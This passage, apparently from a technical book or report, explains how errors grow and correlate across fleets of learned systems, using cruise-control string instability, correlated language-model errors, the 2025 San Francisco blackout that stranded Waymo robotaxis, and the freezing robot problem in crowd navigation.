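Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven different 2018 cars from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car using cruise control followed a lead car that stepped through set speeds. They then fitted the model above, with a reaction delay added, to the follower's recorded speed, and found that all seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

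For one of the seven, a full-size sedan, the fitted values at the shortest setting (a time gap of 0.82 seconds) were *k*₁ = 0.052 and *k*₂ = 0.338. The left side of the inequality is 0.59, far below 2, even ignoring the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds. At the longest setting, 2.05 seconds, it rises only to 0.74 because the car responded more weakly at that setting.

Gunter and colleagues then drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead of it, until the seventh dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control could operate. The system disengaged and the driver had to take over. A disturbance of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph. If every follower had the same gain,

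6*g*⁷ = 25, so *g* = (25/6)^(1/7) ≈ 1.23.

The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph, which corresponds to an average gain of about 1.15. An error of less than 0.1 in the gain was enough to miss the point at which the system switched off. This is a problem for predicting how a line of cars will behave from tests on pairs.

In simulations of the same slowdown, the worst car model's cruise control failed in any line of more than four vehicles, while the best model's kept working in lines of up to 15. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances, and they caution that cruise control may still do better than people. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that some disturbances died out even in unstable lines, when the lines were of moderate length.

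These experiments demonstrate how a disturbance grows, but not that machine learning causes the growth. The researchers programmed the lead car to slow down, and they treated the following cars' software as a black box rather than tracing the growth to a learned output.

Evidence on newer cars is mixed. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) cites some field studies in which cruise control damped disturbances better at longer gaps, and others in which disturbances grew. In *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drove a 2024 Ford Mustang Mach-E and two 2023 Kia Niro EVs behind a Lexus on a quiet road in Georgia. In one-pedal mode, a car brakes when the driver lifts off the accelerator. With cruise control on, speeds and distances varied less in this mode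 than in two-pedal mode, and Zhu and colleagues infer that it could damp disturbances. At the shortest following setting, however, their comparison used only one pair of runs, because they discarded another pair in which one car might have been on the wrong setting or had a faulty GPS position.

In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), automated vehicles now on the road amplified their leader's speed changes more often than human drivers did at 20 and 30 m/s. In one case in twenty, a cluster of them could enlarge a disturbance from head to tail by a factor of more than about 3.5 at 10 m/s, or about 1.4 at 20 m/s. The vehicles already left longer gaps at low speed, where amplification was strongest. Still longer gaps would reduce the road's capacity and might not cure the problem, so the study recommends improving how the vehicles respond to a leader's speed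 changes. None of these comparisons separates learned driving software from hand-written controllers, so it remains unclear whether learning raises or lowers the amplification.

### How a learned model can raise the gain

Uncertain model outputs can make an error grow from one car to the next by adding delay. When a model's estimates of the distance ahead jump around, engineers often smooth them by averaging over time. If a car averages its last ten estimates, taken a tenth of a second apart, the result lags by almost half a second. The delays that Gunter and colleagues fitted include any lag from smoothing, but the researchers could not tell how much of each delay it made up.

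A learned controller may also respond too little to the vehicle in front. In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow another vehicle using a single camera, and tested it on real roads. A car's next movement usually resembles its last one, so a network that receives several past images can score well in training by inferring its own recent motion and continuing it. Researchers call this causal confusion. Such a network may hold its speed when the leader brakes. Zhang and colleagues found that their network was inferring its own motion from background shifts between images, and corrected this by masking everything except the vehicle ahead.

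A model trained to imitate human drivers can also amplify disturbances, because the drivers in its training data do. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) describes a learned car-following model that was string unstable at every steady speed. Adding a penalty for instability during training made it stable at all of them. The paper reports a trade-off between stability and how closely the model matches human driving.

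Imitating human drivers more accurately does not prevent amplification. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models that forecast the next three seconds of motion for five cars in a row, using recordings of motorway traffic. In 62 of the test cases, the real lead car's speed varied enough to measure amplification, and the real drivers amplified the variation in 94% of these. Models trained only for accuracy did so in 83–100% of the cases that could be scored, even though the best of them was wrong about speed by only 0.1 m/s on average. The models' percentages are based on only 11 to 24 cases each, because the models often smoothed away the lead car's variation.

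Wang and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for amplification. The model amplified the disturbance in none of the 62 cases, but its average speed error was 0.35 m/s. The penalty worked less well for longer lines of cars. Across all test cases, 0.65% of forecasts for five cars were unstable, compared with 24.73% for seven.

Which model is better depends on its use. The stable model would give a car wrong predictions of the human drivers ahead, who are likely to amplify disturbances, but its forecasts would be a better pattern for the car's own driving. The results suggest that a system that faithfully imitates human drivers would also amplify disturbances, but they do not measure the gain of any driverless fleet, because all of these models forecast traffic and do not control cars.

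### When every member adds an error of its own

So far a single disturbance has travelled down the line. But if every car runs a learned model, every car also makes mistakes. Let *e*ₙ be the error at member *n*, and let *w*ₙ be the part that this member adds:

*e*ₙ = *g* *e*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ.

Suppose the added errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ², the usual measure of spread. Each member multiplies the variance it receives by *g*² and adds σ². After *n* members the variance is

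σ²(1 + *g*² + *g*⁴ + … + *g*^(2(*n*−1))),

which is σ² times the sum of *g*^(2*k*) for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

| Members | Variance at *g* = 0.9 | Variance at *g* = 1 | Variance at *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ² | 1σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 5 | 3.4σ² | 5σ² | 7.6σ² |
| 10 | 4.6σ² | 10σ² | 27σ² |
| 20 | 5.2σ² | 20σ² | 211σ² |

With a gain of 0.9, the variance levels off near 5.3σ² because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. Even this stable line has more than five times the variance of one member alone. With a gain of 1.1, the variance grows without limit as the line gets longer.

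The values in the table apply to independent errors, which partly cancel. If all the members make the same error, nothing cancels, so ten members at a gain of 1 produce a variance of 100σ² instead of 10σ².

In a tight line of vehicles, each one hides the road from the cameras and laser scanners of those behind it, so a follower may have to steer along the path the vehicle in front has just taken. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) prove in *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* that sideways errors can then add up without limit as the line gets longer, however well each vehicle tracks the one ahead. If a sloping road surface pushes every vehicle off its predecessor's path by the same distance *z*, vehicle number *i* ends up *i* × *z* from the planned path.

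In a simulation, a line of 100 vehicles of varying weight and tyre stiffness drove along a winding 1,390-metre path. The largest error grew from 0.548 metres for the lead vehicle to 45.8 metres for the last. A real vehicle would have left the road long before that, so the figure is best read as a measure of how errors accumulate. When the lead vehicle sent its planned path to all the others by radio, every vehicle's largest error stayed between 0.54 and 0.57 metres.

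Li and colleagues reduced the errors further by also having each vehicle send the one behind it a correction based on its own errors at each point on the road. If the same slope affects all the vehicles equally, each vehicle's error is then 0.53 times that of the one ahead. The hundredth vehicle strayed by at most 0.047 metres. Their "learn-from-predecessor" method uses a fixed formula rather than a trained network, and it depends on the vehicles making similar errors. In a line of 20, its advantage over sharing only the path disappeared once the vehicles' weight and tyre stiffness could differ by about 73% from the values in their controllers.

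Radio messages between cars can also reduce how much a change in speed is amplified from one car to the next, which allows shorter gaps. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a road test in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable when they exchanged data.

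### When the error comes back

A disturbance in a line of systems passes through each system once and leaves at the end, but in a loop it returns to where it started. The loop gain, the product of all the gains around the loop, determines whether the disturbance grows with each round.

Two booksellers on Amazon provided a famous example in 2011. Both offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, and both appeared to use automatic pricing. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices for several days and worked out the rules. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this seller did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered. The loop gain was

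0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27.

At this rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The dearer copy reached $23,698,655.93 before the price came down again.

Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. The first seller's gain was slightly below 1, but too little to offset the other's. The harm came from the interaction between the rules, as in an emergent failure, but both rules were simple multiplications and neither price came from a learned model.

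Cars can form a loop as well. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track, so the effect of each driver's braking eventually returned to that driver. The cars started evenly spaced, but a jam formed without any obstacle. In a later experiment, a single automated car smoothed out such waves of braking.

### Networks with many loops

Members of a larger group often use outputs from several others at once. Let the matrix *G* list all the gains, so that its entry *g*ᵢⱼ is the share of member *j*'s error that member *i* takes on in one round. If *e*ₜ lists everyone's errors after round *t*, then

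*e*ₜ₊₁ = *G* *e*ₜ.

The errors die out from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of *G* is below 1. In each round, *G* multiplies the size of certain error patterns by a fixed factor and may flip or rotate them, but doesn't otherwise change them. The spectral radius is the largest of these factors. For the booksellers, if both update at the same time, it is √1.27, or about 1.13. One trip around the loop takes two updates, so the error grows by a factor of 1.27 per trip.

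In a hypothetical group of three warehouse robots that adjust their position estimates to one another, each robot's new error is 0.4 times the sum of the other robots' errors. If all three start with the same error, each has 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 times that error after one round. The spectral radius is 0.8, and after ten rounds only 11% of the error is left. With a fourth robot of the same kind, each robot takes on errors from three others, so the spectral radius rises to 1.2 and the error after ten rounds is about six times as large as at the start. Each link still has a gain of 0.4, so testing any two or three of the robots together would not show the error growing.

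Teams of language-model agents are networks of this kind too, and researchers have begun to measure how errors grow in them.

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees only that errors eventually disappear. In a line where each car reacts only to the one ahead, an error never returns to a car it has passed, so the spectral radius is 0. The seven sedans still enlarged a slowdown fourfold before it left the line. A system can therefore pass the test for networks and still cause harm before the errors disappear, so a long line also needs string stability.

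### Putting a limit on a learned controller

All these calculations treat the gain as a fixed number, or as one number for each frequency, but learned models often behave less regularly. If a detector has a fixed reporting threshold, a tiny change in the image can make the vehicle brake hard instead of driving steadily. The gain is very large near the threshold and zero elsewhere, so a test with only a few disturbances can easily miss the inputs where it is high.

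In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) deal with this by limiting the gain of a small neural network during training. A conventional controller drives each vehicle, and the network adds a correction for errors in the controller's model of the vehicle. After each training step, they adjust the network's weights so that its gain provably stays below a chosen limit.

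The correction changes how the vehicle moves, and the vehicle's movement is part of the network's next input, so the two form a loop. If the gain from correction to movement is at most γ_d and the gain from movement to correction is at most γ_m, errors cannot build up within the vehicle as long as

γ_d γ_m < 1.

This is the same condition that the booksellers violated, but it uses upper limits on the gains instead of their exact values. Delgado and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on γ_m keeps disturbances bounded along the whole line, however many vehicles it has.

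In tests on three model vehicles of about 4 kg each, a leader and two followers, adding the network to the conventional controller reduced the followers' speed errors by 33% and 30% and their spacing errors by 41% and 12%. However, the spacing error shrank less from the first follower to the second. The second follower's spacing error was 0.63 times the first's without the network and 0.93 times with it. These ratios are not the gain in the proof, because each follower also adds errors of its own. Two followers are also too few to confirm a guarantee about long lines. The proof assumes that motors and brakes carry out every command exactly, which is not true of a car that is already braking as hard as it can.

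## Why do many systems go wrong at the same moment?

Many systems can make errors at the same moment without passing them to one another. For example, low sun can shine into the cameras of every driverless car heading west, and a hundred cars may misread the road in the same minute. Errors are correlated if several systems tend to make them at the same time or on the same inputs.

Correlated errors can lead to an emergent failure when the cars all need the same limited resource, because they then begin to affect one another. If each car slows down on a road of its own, this does not happen. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars needed both space at junctions and the attention of remote staff.

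### How errors become correlated

Cars in one fleet usually run the same model. Two copies of a network produce the same output from the same image, so if one car misreads a sign, the next car to pass it probably will too. Separately developed models can also share weaknesses, because their developers often train them on similar data. If hardly any of that data shows a traffic light with a bag over it, none of the models is likely to recognise one.

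A shared trigger can make even unrelated systems fail together. Snow makes a robotaxi and a delivery robot less reliable on the same morning, whatever software they run. If all the cars in a fleet run the same model, they are also likely to respond to the trigger in the same way.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each of *n* systems errs with probability *p* in a given minute. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err together. The average number of errors is *np* in either case, but the variance is

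*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. The term (*n* − 1)ρ comes from the correlation between each system's errors and those of the *n* − 1 others, so it grows with the size of the fleet. A fleet of 800 cars with an error probability of 1% averages 8 errors a minute. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 25 when ρ = 0.1.

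| Cars | Average errors | Standard deviation at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 800 | 8 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 5.4 | 30 | 95 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any pair of cars, yet it triples the standard deviation in the fleet of 800. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about three times the average as the fleet grows, whereas with independent errors it would shrink relative to the average.

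A correlation of 0.1 can arise without any contact between the cars. Suppose that in 99 minutes out of 100 each car errs with probability 0.0068, and that in the remaining minute something they all encounter raises that probability to 0.32. The long-run average is still about 1%, but about 5 of the 800 cars err in an ordinary minute and more than 250 err in the bad one. An operator who assumed independence might hire enough staff to help 20 cars at once, expecting them to fall short in fewer than one minute in 3,000. The staff would instead fall short by more than 200 cars in one minute out of every 100.

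### Separate programmers, common mistakes

Engineers once hoped to prevent simultaneous failures by having several teams write the same program separately. The machine runs all the versions and follows the majority, so a mistake in one version does no harm unless others make it too. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together once in a million cases.

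In 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

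Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect only about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

Contact between the students probably doesn't explain the shared faults. Knight and Leveson had told them not to discuss the project, and the common faults they first analysed all involved programs from both universities. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who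 work separately make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not generalize, since the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and covered a single task. They wrote that having several versions might still help, but by less than one would predict by assuming that the versions fail independently. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two accused these critics of misdescribing it.

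None of the 27 programs involved machine learning, so the experiment shows only the mechanism. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. If language models write the versions, the versions are independent only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

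### How often language models share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

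When two models both got a question wrong, they were only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer. More accurate models also gave matching wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the pattern among accurate models, since two models that both gave the true answer would both be marked wrong.

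These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose once both have erred. How often both err is a separate matter, and it depends on their error rates as well as the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine the case in which two models check the same claims and both accept a false one. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

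*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%. Replacing one model to reduce the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, but much of that gain disappears if the new model is less accurate. Cutting both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it further, to 6.8%.

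Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests on 15 models with published weights. They used probes, simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator who buys a second model from a different company as a safeguard may therefore gain very little.

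Recent measurements also suggest that using different brands of model offers weak protection against shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities they could not look up.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that models tended to make similar errors on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83 across all pairs, or 0.64 to 0.67 when extreme values count for less. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, and faults in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared errors.

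When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Gorbett and colleagues cite similar work on panels of language models that grade other models' answers, in which nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

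Some kinds of variety do help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models write by running pairs of answers through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts have a similar structure. When teams of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for dissimilar structure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. After Tieman and Markou controlled for structural similarity, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors.

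All these studies used fixed questions, so they provide little evidence about how often driving models from different companies would fail together. When all the cars in a fleet run the same model, how strongly their errors correlate depends mostly on how similar the situations they encounter are. A blackout, for example, creates similar situations at hundreds of junctions at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

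On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that the cars are designed to wait for the answer and that it usually comes promptly.

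*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed two weeks later, gives the city's account. Together, the two filings give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
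| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

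Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company blog post, describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but some that were waiting for a reply stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

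Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In 96% of these stoppages the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and an official summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreport the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

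The number of stoppages is still hard to interpret. Waymo points out that some had nothing to do with dark signals, such as stops at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. If that other vehicle was a Waymo waiting for a reply, the first stoppage caused the second, but the count does not separate such cases. Waymo also withheld how long each stoppage lasted. The 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more add up to at least 53 hours, and the total could be several times that.

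SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one autonomous vehicle. In seven incidents, immobilised Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA considers its count too low because staff put more urgent emergency work ahead of writing reports.

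The overload also spread to a second queue. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The waiting left them less time for emergency calls, which were already 40% above average that day.

### Why a small excess leads to long waits

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many people were answering them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, which is plenty if few cars need help at once.

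Some invented figures show how quickly this can change. Suppose the cars send 120 requests a minute and the staff can answer 100. Demand exceeds capacity by only a fifth, but the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue has to wait

600 / 100 = 6 minutes.

If demand then drops to 90 requests a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another hour to clear it. In a small fleet the queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

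Blocked streets can push in the other direction. Suppose that once waits are long, every five requests lead to one more, from a car that gets stuck behind those waiting. Then 90 original requests a minute cause 18 further ones, which cause 3.6 more, and so on. The total is

90 / (1 − 0.2) = 112.5 requests a minute,

which is more than the staff can answer. When replies are quick, nobody gets stuck and 90 requests a minute are manageable. But if a short surge creates a backlog, the extra requests can keep the queue growing after the surge is over. This is a loop like that of the two booksellers, with a gain of 0.2. A gain that low could not make errors grow without limit, but it is enough to push a busy service past its capacity.

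The order of the answers matters too. If car A blocks car B and car B blocks car C, C can't use an answer until A and B have moved. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that images from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others, and suggested that staff might have to free particular cars first. He speculated that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

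### Does the blackout count as an emergent failure?

The blackout meets the definition only if an uncertain output of a learned model triggered the stoppages, which is likely but unproven. In its filing, Waymo describes the requests as a cautious way to handle uncertainty at dark signals, and the cars did not send one at every dark signal. But Waymo does not say there whether a model's low confidence or a fixed rule prompted each request. Its blog post attributes the practice to "an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, which is consistent with either cause.

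The harm depended on the cars affecting one another. A single car at a dark signal would have received its answer quickly and driven on. When hundreds of cars sent requests, each request lengthened the wait for the others, even for cars on the far side of the city. A stopped car could also hold up the cars behind it.

It is harder to tell how much harm would have occurred if the cars had not shared a queue. The afternoon is a rough comparison, because signals were already dark but staff could still keep up with requests. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals during those first hours, which suggests that the backlog caused most of the harm. But requests surged at about nightfall, when dark signals may have been harder to recognise and traffic may have been heavier. The car that blocked firefighters at 2:20 p.m. also stopped well before the surge, so a backlog can hardly explain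 that incident.

Even with these gaps, the blackout fits the definition better than the standoffs in Austin do, because the operator itself has described how uncertainty in many cars delayed all of them. An early rival explanation, that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff, now looks less likely because Waymo later reported slow replies but no loss of contact. Experts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had suspected a lost connection, and Smith considered it too.

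Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended it about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. The incident could still be an emergent failure, because the software in each car can work as intended while the company misjudges what hundreds of cars will do together.

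Smith attributes the problem to design, arguing that gridlock is difficult to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system. On the evening of the blackout, hundreds of cars sent versions of the same request, and the staff answered them one at a time. More staff would have shortened the queue, as Koopman's reading implies, but the cars would still have sent separate requests about a blackout that the company already knew of. Waymo's later decision to send its cars information about regional outages fits Smith's explanation. That information cannot resolve every request, because a car must also determine whether the junction in front of it is clear.

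### The jam of 4 July 2026

Seven months later, Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco again, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens were stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. According to Trock, Waymo's employees and the local authorities took several hours to reach the cars and clear them.

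The cars whose batteries ran out failed together because they had all spent the evening in the same traffic. The failures at the dark signals also had a shared trigger, but machine learning may not have played any part in the battery failures.

There are signs that uncertain outputs played a part earlier in the evening. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the cars "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians". In his account, they had become immobilised only by the end of the fireworks. If the cars waited because their forecasts of where people would walk were uncertain, the waiting could have lengthened the jam that drained their batteries. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, much of which the bridge closure would have caused even without robotaxis.

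Remote assistance may have been a bottleneck again. ABC7 San Francisco reported that many people in the area lost mobile service, and Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time. Either problem could explain why the cars got stuck, but the public reports do not show how many had asked for help, lost their connection or run out of power.

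## Why do cautious systems block one another?

A delivery robot that is unsure where a pedestrian will walk usually waits until the way is clear. This works because the pedestrian keeps walking. But if two robots wait for each other, the way never clears. Researchers first studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a single robot stops in a crowd and cannot get going again.

### The freezing robot problem

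*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's planner rates every forward path as unsafe once a crowd is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

Widening forecasts are one cause. A robot can measure where a person is now but not where they will be, so a forecast becomes less certain with every second it looks ahead. Suppose a person walks towards a robot down the middle of a lane 4 metres wide, and the standard deviation of the person's forecast sideways position grows by 0.5 metres a second. The band that contains the person with 95% probability reaches 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so its width in metres after *t* seconds is

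2 × 1.96 × 0.5*t* = 1.96*t*.

After one second the band is about 2 metres wide, which leaves a metre on each side for a small robot. After two seconds it is 3.9 metres wide and fills the lane. If the two would meet later than that, the planner finds no path outside the band and the robot stops.

If only one person is in the lane, the freeze ends by itself. As the person approaches, the robot doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, so the band narrows. In a crowd, the next person's band may fill the gap this opens before the robot can use it.

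*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better forecasts of each person cannot solve the problem in general. A planner might know exactly where four people walking side by side would go if the robot were not there. That forecast shows them staying side by side, with no gap, even though they would make room for someone coming the other way. As more people occupy a fixed space, the best remaining path gets worse, even without any uncertainty about individuals. On this account, the forecast's main error is leaving out people's reactions to the robot.

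### Predicting both parties together

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together. One way would be to assume that people always give way to the robot, but he rejects this because it would make the robot pushy and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The probability of a combination of paths is then proportional to

ψ × P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × P(second person's path) × …

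The factor ψ makes combinations less likely if they bring two members close together. For each pair and each moment, it includes the term

1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* is roughly the closest that pedestrians come to each other, and α is a number just below 1. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if both are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are *h* apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance.

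The software draws many combinations of paths, weights each by ψ, and moves the robot one step along its path in the most probable combination. It repeats this with new observations. In the 4-metre lane, combinations in which the robot and the person each move a little to one side now get a high weight, so the planner has a path to follow. If the person doesn't move over, the observations soon outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

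Trautman first tested this on recordings of a crowd outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and goal as a person who had walked through the crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the people and 403 for a planner that did not account for cooperation. However, the people in the recordings had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the robot took. The test therefore shows that the planner predicted the gap, but it does not show that people would make room for a robot.

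In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a robot across 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs over about three months. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

The cooperative planners had a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds, so the last column below shows each unsafe rate recalculated for the first planner's mix of crowd densities.

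| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperation, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

At equal crowd densities, the best planner was about twice as safe as the one without cooperation, though the estimates for the densest crowds rest on only a few runs. Without adjusting for density, it was more than three times as safe. The planner in the second row modeled individual people more crudely than the one in the first but was still safer, which supports Trautman's argument that cooperation matters more than precise individual forecasts.

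The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise. A simpler planner, which only changed its speed along a straight line, was always safe but could not get through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, even the cooperative planners were no longer safe.

### How newer planners fare

The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that learned planners still often freeze, or stop moving, in crowded places because they rate most nearby actions as risky. Some newer methods predict where a robot is likely to freeze and adjust its speed to keep it out of those areas.

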